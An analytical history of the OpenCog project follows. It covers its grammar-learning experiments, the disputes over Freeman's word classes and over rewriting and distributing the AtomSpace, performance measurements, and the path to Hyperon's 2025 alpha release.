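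Several of the scores Vepstas gave that spring were predictions. In April he claimed that someone could put random errors into 30% of the correct parses and still learn a grammar with more than 80% accuracy, though he said he couldn't prove it. Goertzel thought this was probably true with enough data, but was less sure about a corpus as small as theirs, and said the MST parses were much worse than 30% wrong. He suggested that Kolonin run the test. It would have been useful, but averaging removes random errors, so success wouldn't have shown whether MST parses were good enough. In June Vepstas predicted F1 scores of at least 0.65 or 0.7, and with luck 0.8, for grammars learned from MI or neural scores on a big enough corpus. He also expected nearly 1.0 if the team learned a grammar from the output of a different parser, such as the Stanford parser, and scored it against that same parser.

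Vepstas had also been too confident about an earlier benchmark. In April he said that Deniz Yuret, whose 1998 thesis had used MI to link words, got better than 80% accuracy, so the team should too. Goertzel found a figure of 53% in a later Yuret paper. When Vepstas checked the thesis in June, he found a typical precision of 65%, a best of 75%, and recall between 40% and 50%.

To test the convergence claim, Vepstas proposed that the team build two corpora, 10 and 100 times larger than its current one, then run the sequential, MI and neural inputs on both. He expected the three grammars to become more alike, although he admitted it might take 1,000 times as much text. Goertzel replied the same day that everyone understood the claim, but that it wasn't clear when a corpus of feasible size would be "large enough".

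Vepstas's answer was to measure how much text the learner needs to recover several known grammars with an F1 of 0.95, and to expect about the same amount to be enough for an unknown one. This probably underestimates the amount, because the known grammars would come with clean parses and the unknown one with noisy ones. His other suggestion, to compare the learned dictionaries directly with each other as the corpus grows, was better because it measures convergence itself and doesn't require assuming that Link Grammar is right.

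### What happened to the project

Nobody seems to have run the test on the larger corpora. According to OpenCog's *Learning*, the overview of Vepstas's version of the project, its developers realised in 2019 that English text didn't give them enough control to measure how well the learner worked, so they decided to invent random grammars, generate sentences from them and see whether the software could recover the rules. By May 2021 they had automated most of this and made some first runs, but the random grammars tended to produce text with about as much structure as white noise. By November 2022 Vepstas had "mothballed" the calibration work as not workable for the time being and gone back to natural language. He had working code for most of the steps, up to parsing text again with the learned dictionary, but was still joining them into one system. The code repository had changed as recently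 as 16 June 2025, the day ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked it.

Kolonin's team published its work in at least two papers, *Unsupervised language learning in OpenCog* and *Programmatic Link Grammar induction for unsupervised language learning*, both cited in *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning* (2022). Goertzel continued with neural models but changed how he used them. In *Guiding Symbolic Natural Language Grammar Induction via Transformer-Based Sequence Probabilities* (2020), Goertzel, Suárez-Madrigal and Yu used a network to estimate how probable whole sentences were, and used those estimates to guide the clustering of words and the search for rules. For instance, if sentences remain probable when "cat" replaces "dog", the two words may belong in the same cluster. They offered only a proof-of-concept example.

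An outside critic, Mikhaylovskiy (2022), also blamed the word pairs. *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models* argued that learning from them alone is flawed because it ignores context, and that this flaw is consistent with the "unimpressive results" so far. The criticism supports Goertzel's reason for turning to BERT, but not any particular way of using it.

### Are there more classes than words?

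Rob Freeman thought it was a mistake to try to learn a fixed set of classes. Vepstas had written on the AGI list on 9 February 2019 that however finely one divides the nouns, one needs fewer classes than there are words. Freeman later asked in the same thread how anyone could know that. There are far more ways to group words than there are words. Ten words, for example, can form 1,023 groups. He believed that many of these groupings are useful but contradict one another, so a system can't learn them all in advance and has to form the right ones in each context. He suggested doing this with a network of oscillating units, in which words that belong together in that context would oscillate in sync.

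"Strong" and "powerful" illustrate his point. Both words can come before "argument", but only "strong" normally comes before "tea", so whether they belong to one class depends on the word that follows.

Vepstas's approach can handle this example because a word may have several disjuncts and belong to several classes, and the parser uses context to choose among them. In March 2019 Vepstas gave "saw" one entry for cutting wood and another for seeing it. He thought that five or six classes would give a very poor grammar, 200 or 300 a passable one, and 3,000 to 8,000 a "quite decent" model of language. In a paper that Freeman quoted, Vepstas accepted that words can in theory be divided into classes in more than one way, but said that this ambiguity mostly disappears because real words have only a few senses.

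Vepstas and Freeman both let context determine the choice of class, but they disagree about whether the software can list the choices beforehand. The 1,023 possible groups don't settle this, since most would be useless. Freeman also cited a 60-year-old argument by Noam Chomsky about learning the sounds of a language, which Freeman said had shown the same ambiguity in practice. A more direct test would be whether the number of classes a learner needs levels off or keeps climbing as it processes more text. The corpora 10 and 100 times larger could also have given some evidence on this.

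### After the success of language models

By May 2024, when large language models could converse fluently, members of the AGI list were looking back at OpenCog. Matt Mahoney described it as a hodgepodge of a hand-coded parser, a toy vision system and a fuzzy-logic knowledge store that its developers had never managed to combine despite years of work. He said OpenCog had never had a language-learning algorithm, and he suspected that language models would make Hyperon irrelevant.

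Freeman replied that OpenCog did have one, and that this had been its mistake. He said he had been telling Vepstas since 2011 that formal grammars for natural language are "unlearnable". The people who succeeded had only tried to predict words. But he also called language models a dead end, because training freezes their groupings in place, and said that a network like Hyperon's might be a better basis if its developers gave up looking for a symbolic representation.

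The 2019 tests show that Freeman was right about the algorithm. The success of language models also refutes a practical assumption behind the project, that software needs an explicit grammar before it can handle language well. But it doesn't show that grammars can't be learned. Language models became fluent without an explicit grammar, using vastly more text and computing power than Kolonin's team or anyone else gave the grammar learners. OpenCog's failure to learn a good grammar from one collection of children's books is weak evidence about what a grammar learner could do with text from the Web.

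Later work gives some reason to doubt Freeman's stronger claim. Kai, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained a parser together with a transformer on translation and language-understanding tasks, without any examples of correct parses, in *Leveraging Grammar Induction for Language Understanding and Generation*. The parser's output, phrases and links between words, guided the transformer's attention. The combined model outperformed both an ordinary transformer and models that relied on ready-made parsers, so software can learn grammatical structure that is useful for a task. This still falls far short of the complete, readable dictionary that Vepstas wanted, and the parser learned through a neural network's training on its tasks, while his method relies on counting.

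## Evidence from running and maintaining the software

The arguments about the AtomSpace were based on more years of use but fewer measurements than the grammar experiments. They peaked in April 2021, when Goertzel's group was deciding how much of OpenCog to replace.

### The rewrite dispute

In *AGI Discussion Forum*, Goertzel (2021) invited the OpenCog group on 16 April to a series of video discussions about Hyperon. Vepstas asked the next day what Hyperon was. Goertzel said its two main parts were a distributed AtomSpace, which would spread a knowledge base over many machines, and the language then called Atomese 2. His group had a prototype that shared no code with OpenCog, but he said they hadn't yet decided what to keep.

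Vepstas feared that they would rewrite everything. He warned that most such rewrites are "a dire mistake", and that most of the others cost far too much and finish years late. He cited no cases, but argued that developers underestimate the work because an idea that is easy to understand feels quick to program. When they say three to six months, he said, their manager secretly multiplies by two to four and the executive above doubles the result, so a six-month estimate becomes two to four years.

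He also thought the distributed part was unnecessary because the AtomSpace was "already distributed". A program could connect to AtomSpaces on other computers, exchange Atoms with them, or run a query there and get back only the matches. Adrian Borucki, another member of the group, replied that this sounded like *remote* access. By distribution, Borucki meant something like 100 machines that each hold a piece of one AtomSpace, with software that sends a query to all of them and pools the answers. Vepstas answered that he was supplying "mechanism", not "policy", and compared his code to a fleet of trucks that users could send wherever they liked. He said that searching 23 other machines would take only a simple program to pass on the request and collect the results.

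That simple program would fail on some queries. Suppose one machine stores "Tom is a cat", another stores "a cat is an animal", and a user asks for everything that belongs to some kind of animal. Neither machine has a complete match, so both return nothing and there are no answers to pool. Either the machines must exchange partial matches or someone must store related Atoms on the same machine. On 23 April Vepstas himself listed the difficulty of dividing the data well, along with crashed machines, missing passwords and uneven workloads, and said that nothing in OpenCog found good divisions automatically. Goertzel concluded that the prototype was "not actually very close" to what Hyperon needed. Borucki's distinction was fair, because Vepstas had built the communication layer of a distributed database and most of the rest was still to do.

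Vepstas doubted that anyone needed the rest. On 22 April he called a distributed AtomSpace "a solution looking for a problem". If a program's data outgrew memory, its developers could shrink the problem or move rarely used data to disk, and if the program was slow, they could split its work across several machines. He wanted people to use the existing system and bring him a case he could measure, because a database designed for imaginary users might have the wrong features and optimize the wrong operations.

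### Goertzel's cases

Goertzel replied the same day with four projects that he said memory and speed had held back:

- The genomics AtomSpace contained only a small part of the biomedical knowledge his group wanted in it. Hedra Seid, who ran PLN on it, had to limit the data she imported and restrict some queries to a few genes.
- The neural-guided grammar learning that he and Andres Suárez-Madrigal prototyped in 2020 needed more data than one machine could hold in memory.
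- Geisweiller had searched records of past reasoning for patterns that could tell PLN which steps to try next. This was "incredibly slow".
- A colleague named Shujing had mined the behaviour of agents in a game world, and ended up building her own specialised storage to do it.

Nobody had complained to Vepstas about memory or speed before, and he thought it unfair to blame the AtomSpace a year later. He suspected that the algorithms were at fault and that the number of combinations they had to try was exploding. If so, more hardware would help very little. If each further step of reasoning multiplies the possibilities by ten, for example, 100 machines allow only two more steps than one. Goertzel answered that some problems were too obvious and severe for bug reports and gradual improvement.

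Vepstas also claimed that it is effectively impossible to optimise software without a specific use in mind. Goertzel offered graphics chips as a counter-example. Engineers had made them fast at matrix arithmetic for computer graphics, and neural networks turned out to need the same arithmetic. Methods that gave poor results in the 1980s and 1990s gave exciting ones on the new hardware, with no change to the core algorithms.

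This is a good reply to the claim that disappointing results must be the algorithm's fault, but it is weaker support for Goertzel's plan. The chips' designers had a use they could measure, which is what Vepstas was asking for, and we can't infer from the chips' success with neural networks which other neglected methods would have improved with scale. Goertzel could have strengthened his case with results that got steadily better as the data grew towards the limit of one machine's memory, but he gave none in the thread.

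### Twenty times faster

Around Christmas 2019 Michael Duncan, who managed the genomics project, asked Vepstas to make its code run faster. There was a general sense that the AtomSpace was too slow. Vepstas restructured the genomics code without changing the AtomSpace and measured a 20-fold speedup. He said he had made 10 or 15 changes that each sped it up by 5%, 10% or 30%, and that the gains compounded.

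Fifteen equal changes would each have to add about 22% to the speed to reach a factor of 20. Ten would each have to add about 35%, which is above his range, and an even mix of fifteen changes at 5%, 10% and 30% gives a factor of less than 8. So most of the changes must have been near the top of the range, unless he meant cuts in running time, since a 30% cut makes a program 43% faster. The individual figures were probably rough recollections, but they don't give much reason to doubt the total.

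In this program, most of the delay came from the code that used the AtomSpace. Anyone who blamed the AtomSpace for another slow program would first need to measure where the time went. But the result doesn't settle whether the system can scale. Faster code still needs somewhere to store its data, and how much more data it can process depends on how running time grows with the amount of data. If running time grows with the square of the data, as Potapov had found with his video search, a program that is 20 times faster can handle only about 4.5 times as much data in the same time. Goertzel said that the recent optimisations had helped but didn't "remotely come close" to solving the problem.

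While studying the genomics code, Vepstas noticed that it repeated certain queries. He added a cache to the AtomSpace to save their results, which improved performance by another 30%. Without a running program to measure, he said, nobody would have guessed that this was worth doing. Goertzel objected that Senna had built an index in 2017 to speed up pattern searches, but agreed that it wasn't quite the same idea.

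Two other figures supported Vepstas's position. Storing Atoms on a local disk through RocksDB, a database from Facebook, was 10 or 12 times faster than his older connection to the Postgres database. He put this down to the time spent sending data over a network, which would also slow a distributed AtomSpace. But he admitted that he had over-engineered the Postgres code, so the network may explain only part of the gap. In June 2023 he wrote that Amir Plivatsky's tuning had made Link Grammar about 100 times faster than a decade earlier, an average gain of about 58% a year.

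### FlyBase and the limits of memory

The first figure for memory came two years after the dispute. In *OpenCog Hyperon status?*, Ivan V. (2023) asked the group on 1 March how far Hyperon had got. Goertzel replied on 12 March that his team was using FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genetics, as the first serious test of its distributed AtomSpace. Duncan had also asked Vepstas about loading FlyBase into the original AtomSpace, and Vepstas had written a bridge between the two over the Christmas break.

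On 16 March Vepstas reported that FlyBase had 194 tables and 460 million rows, and would take about 680 GB of memory. Rows share many Atoms, so each row needed an average of 2.6, and each Atom took about 570 bytes including its place in the indexes. The 680 GB figure was probably an extrapolation, since Duncan had written three days earlier that the result was too large for the machines available.

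Vepstas could point out that a rented machine with 1 TB of memory would have more than enough room for all the data, but Goertzel could respond that a single database about one kind of insect had outgrown his team's machines, and they planned to reason over much more of biology. Duncan's message also gave reason to doubt that Hyperon had already solved the problem, because SingularityNET's own import had hit the same limit and the team was now trying to convert the database directly into MeTTa.

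Vepstas accepted that some datasets would never fit in memory. His bridge loaded only the rows and columns a program touched. If memory still filled up, a component called CachingProxyNode would remove the Atoms that had gone unused the longest, leaving the originals on disk or on another machine. He said this was how to build a distributed AtomSpace, and that it already worked and was "waiting for users".

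Caching of this kind suits a program that repeatedly reads a small part of the data, such as one studying a few genes. It can fail completely when a program sweeps through all the data. Suppose memory has room for three Atoms and the program reads A, B, C and D in a repeating cycle. The cache drops A to make room for D, but the program needs A next. The cache then drops B to bring A back, and so on, so every read goes to the disk. Mining a whole database for patterns can work much like this. Vepstas's proposal therefore suits some of Goertzel's genomics queries much better than his pattern-mining cases.

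### Requests, users and "Fossils"

In the 2021 thread Vepstas complained of a "dysfunctional mode of operation" in OpenCog, in which people eagerly proposed features that nobody used once they arrived. The summer before, he had announced a code repository for the kind of "policy" Borucki was describing. It met with "a big collective yawn", so he stopped work on it. He thought OpenCog's biggest problem was its lack of users, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use the software. Goertzel replied that his group had an eldercare robot, genomics research and experiments with Minecraft agents, and would use any improvement that really helped them.

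The FlyBase bridge is a small example that mostly supports this complaint. On 13 March 2023 Vepstas wrote that he was still waiting for meaningful feedback and suspected that Duncan hadn't tried the bridge. Duncan answered the same day that he had run the example code and it had worked "without a hitch". But he hadn't told Vepstas until then, and his colleagues were importing the data in another way.

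Three months later, on 17 June, Vepstas proposed in the thread *OpenCog.org website* to sort OpenCog's parts under four headings: the AtomSpace and its supporting tools, Hyperon, an "Incubator" for experiments, and "OpenCog Classic" for everything obsolete. Ivan V. suggested calling the obsolete parts "Fossils" instead, and Vepstas adopted the name. The obsolete parts included PLN, the rule engine, attention allocation, the robot software and the original MOSES, which together made up most of the architecture Goertzel had designed. By 3 July Vepstas had written a post-mortem for each, explaining the idea and what went wrong, on wiki pages that anyone who disagreed could edit.

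OpenCog's page for the rule engine praises it as general enough to implement any logic, but lists its weakness as "The lead developer walked away." The code is "slowly bit-rotting", meaning it gradually stops working as the software around it changes. PLN, the pattern miner and RelEx2Logic all ran on this engine, so the developer's departure put all three at risk.

Vepstas wrote in his June message that attention allocation had been replaced by the proxy nodes that route Atoms between memory, disk and other machines. These cover only part of its original job, which also included choosing what the reasoner should consider first. MOSES had been partly rebuilt to run on the AtomSpace, and Vepstas called this version "problematic" as a whole. He still wanted to salvage its methods for adjusting the settings of candidate programs, which he needed for training on video and audio, and its methods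 for managing separate populations of those programs.

OpenCog's project page describes the Fossils as educational experiments that "turned out to be unworkable". That is too strong for the rule engine, since losing a maintainer doesn't show that a method can't work. Goertzel's group also hadn't given up on PLN. They were testing it in MeTTa in March 2023, which surprised Vepstas, who thought they had abandoned it. The Fossils are good evidence that the project had more parts than its people could maintain, but much weaker evidence for Vepstas's view that wiring such parts together could never produce intelligence.

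### MeTTa on the AtomSpace

Vepstas had also offered Goertzel a way to keep the old database under the new language. On 11 March 2023 he told Ivan V. that he had begun a version of MeTTa running on the AtomSpace. It had one working example, but he expected the rest to be "easy". The hardest part would be MeTTa's "=" operator, which matches two patterns that may both have gaps, and OpenCog already had code for that. In July he promised "a huge performance boost and instant scalability", and recommended the idea as a way to get Hyperon working while its developers finished something more ambitious.

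Goertzel declined on 10 July. He saw some short-term advantages, but his team was focusing on a new AtomSpace, written in the programming language Rust and integrated with the MeTTa interpreter. To make MeTTa run faster, Greg Meredith's group was translating it into rholang, a language built for running many processes at once. Goertzel expected an alpha version of that system by the end of August.

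Vepstas had no benchmark to support his promise. OpenCog's *MeTTa on the AtomSpace* (2023) describes version 0.0.1, which could import "a fraction" of the language. He created its repository on 12 May 2023, and a check by an index in January 2025 found no changes after that day. Supporting the rest of the language would probably have been harder than he thought. TrueAGI's *Releases*, the change log for Hyperon's main interpreter, shows developers still correcting MeTTa's type checking in version 0.2.9, though some of that work may reflect changes to the language itself.

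The idea of running MeTTa on a mature engine was sound, however. The forum post *MeTTa language transpiler* introduces PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s. PeTTa gets its speed from an existing Prolog system, and SingularityNET's team helped develop PeTTa. Goertzel's group thus ended up with something like Vepstas's shortcut, using Prolog instead of the AtomSpace. It is unknown whether the AtomSpace would have been as fast.

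### Hyperon's forecasts and the two code bases today

In March 2023 Goertzel expected alpha versions of the MeTTa interpreter and the distributed AtomSpace "any month now". He expected efficient parallel processing through rholang in early September, and thought that by early autumn Hyperon would be controlling Minecraft agents and guiding language models towards more truthful answers. That October Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as mostly a new system, so the rewrite that Vepstas had feared was under way.

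The ASI Alliance, a partnership of SingularityNET with the companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS, announced Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 in Lisbon in November 2025. *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, a post on the alliance's forum, calls this the framework's "first public release". By that measure, the release came 32 months after it was said to be due "any month now". This somewhat overstates the delay, because much of the code was already public, but Vepstas's warning about schedules had held up well.

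Sandra (2025) asked on the Hyperon forum what the alpha contained. The reply listed the distributed AtomSpace, a fast AtomSpace engine called MORK, and several MeTTa interpreters, including PeTTa, but didn't mention rholang. She also asked whether the framework would run on the Alliance's new blockchain test network, and the quick answer was "not yet".

Goertzel said at the launch that Hyperon now had "extremely fast and scalable" versions of both the AtomSpace and MeTTa, but that work remained. SingularityNET told DL News that MORK made the AtomSpace fast and that the distributed version spread it across clusters of machines. SingularityNET's *DAS*, the user's guide to the distributed version, promises storage for "essentially arbitrarily large knowledge bases". If it performs as described, this is the system Borucki asked for in 2021. But the Alliance's announcement has no benchmark against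 the original AtomSpace. Vepstas had doubted that a new AtomSpace could beat his, and the obvious test would be to load FlyBase into both and time the same queries.

Development has continued. Goertzel and colleagues opened the repository for the distributed AtomSpace in March 2024 and were still changing it on 2 March 2026, when it had 109 open issues. The newest version of the Hyperon package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is 0.2.10, from February 2026. In October 2026, the package's PyPI page still described Hyperon as being at an "active pre-alpha stage". That label may be out of date or apply mainly to this package, which contains the reference interpreter. The Hyperon forum describes that interpreter as a tool for experiments and prototypes.

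Hyperon is also used with language models, which Mahoney had suspected would make it irrelevant. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, whose agents combine a language model with a knowledge graph built on Hyperon's AtomSpace. The graph gives the agents a longer memory and more ways to reason. Goertzel calls the result "not yet an AGI", but it is a working application of his database. He doesn't say whether the agents need more memory than one machine has.

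The original AtomSpace is still in development too. ecosyste.ms recorded a change on 1 May 2025, the day it last checked. As of May 2026, OpenCog's project page lists research on connecting agents to the outside world, controlling what they pay attention to, and sending AtomSpace data to graphics chips. MeTTa on the AtomSpace is still in the Incubator as a proof of concept. According to the page, OpenCog's commercial projects "don't pay the bills", and its developers have far more ideas than time or money.
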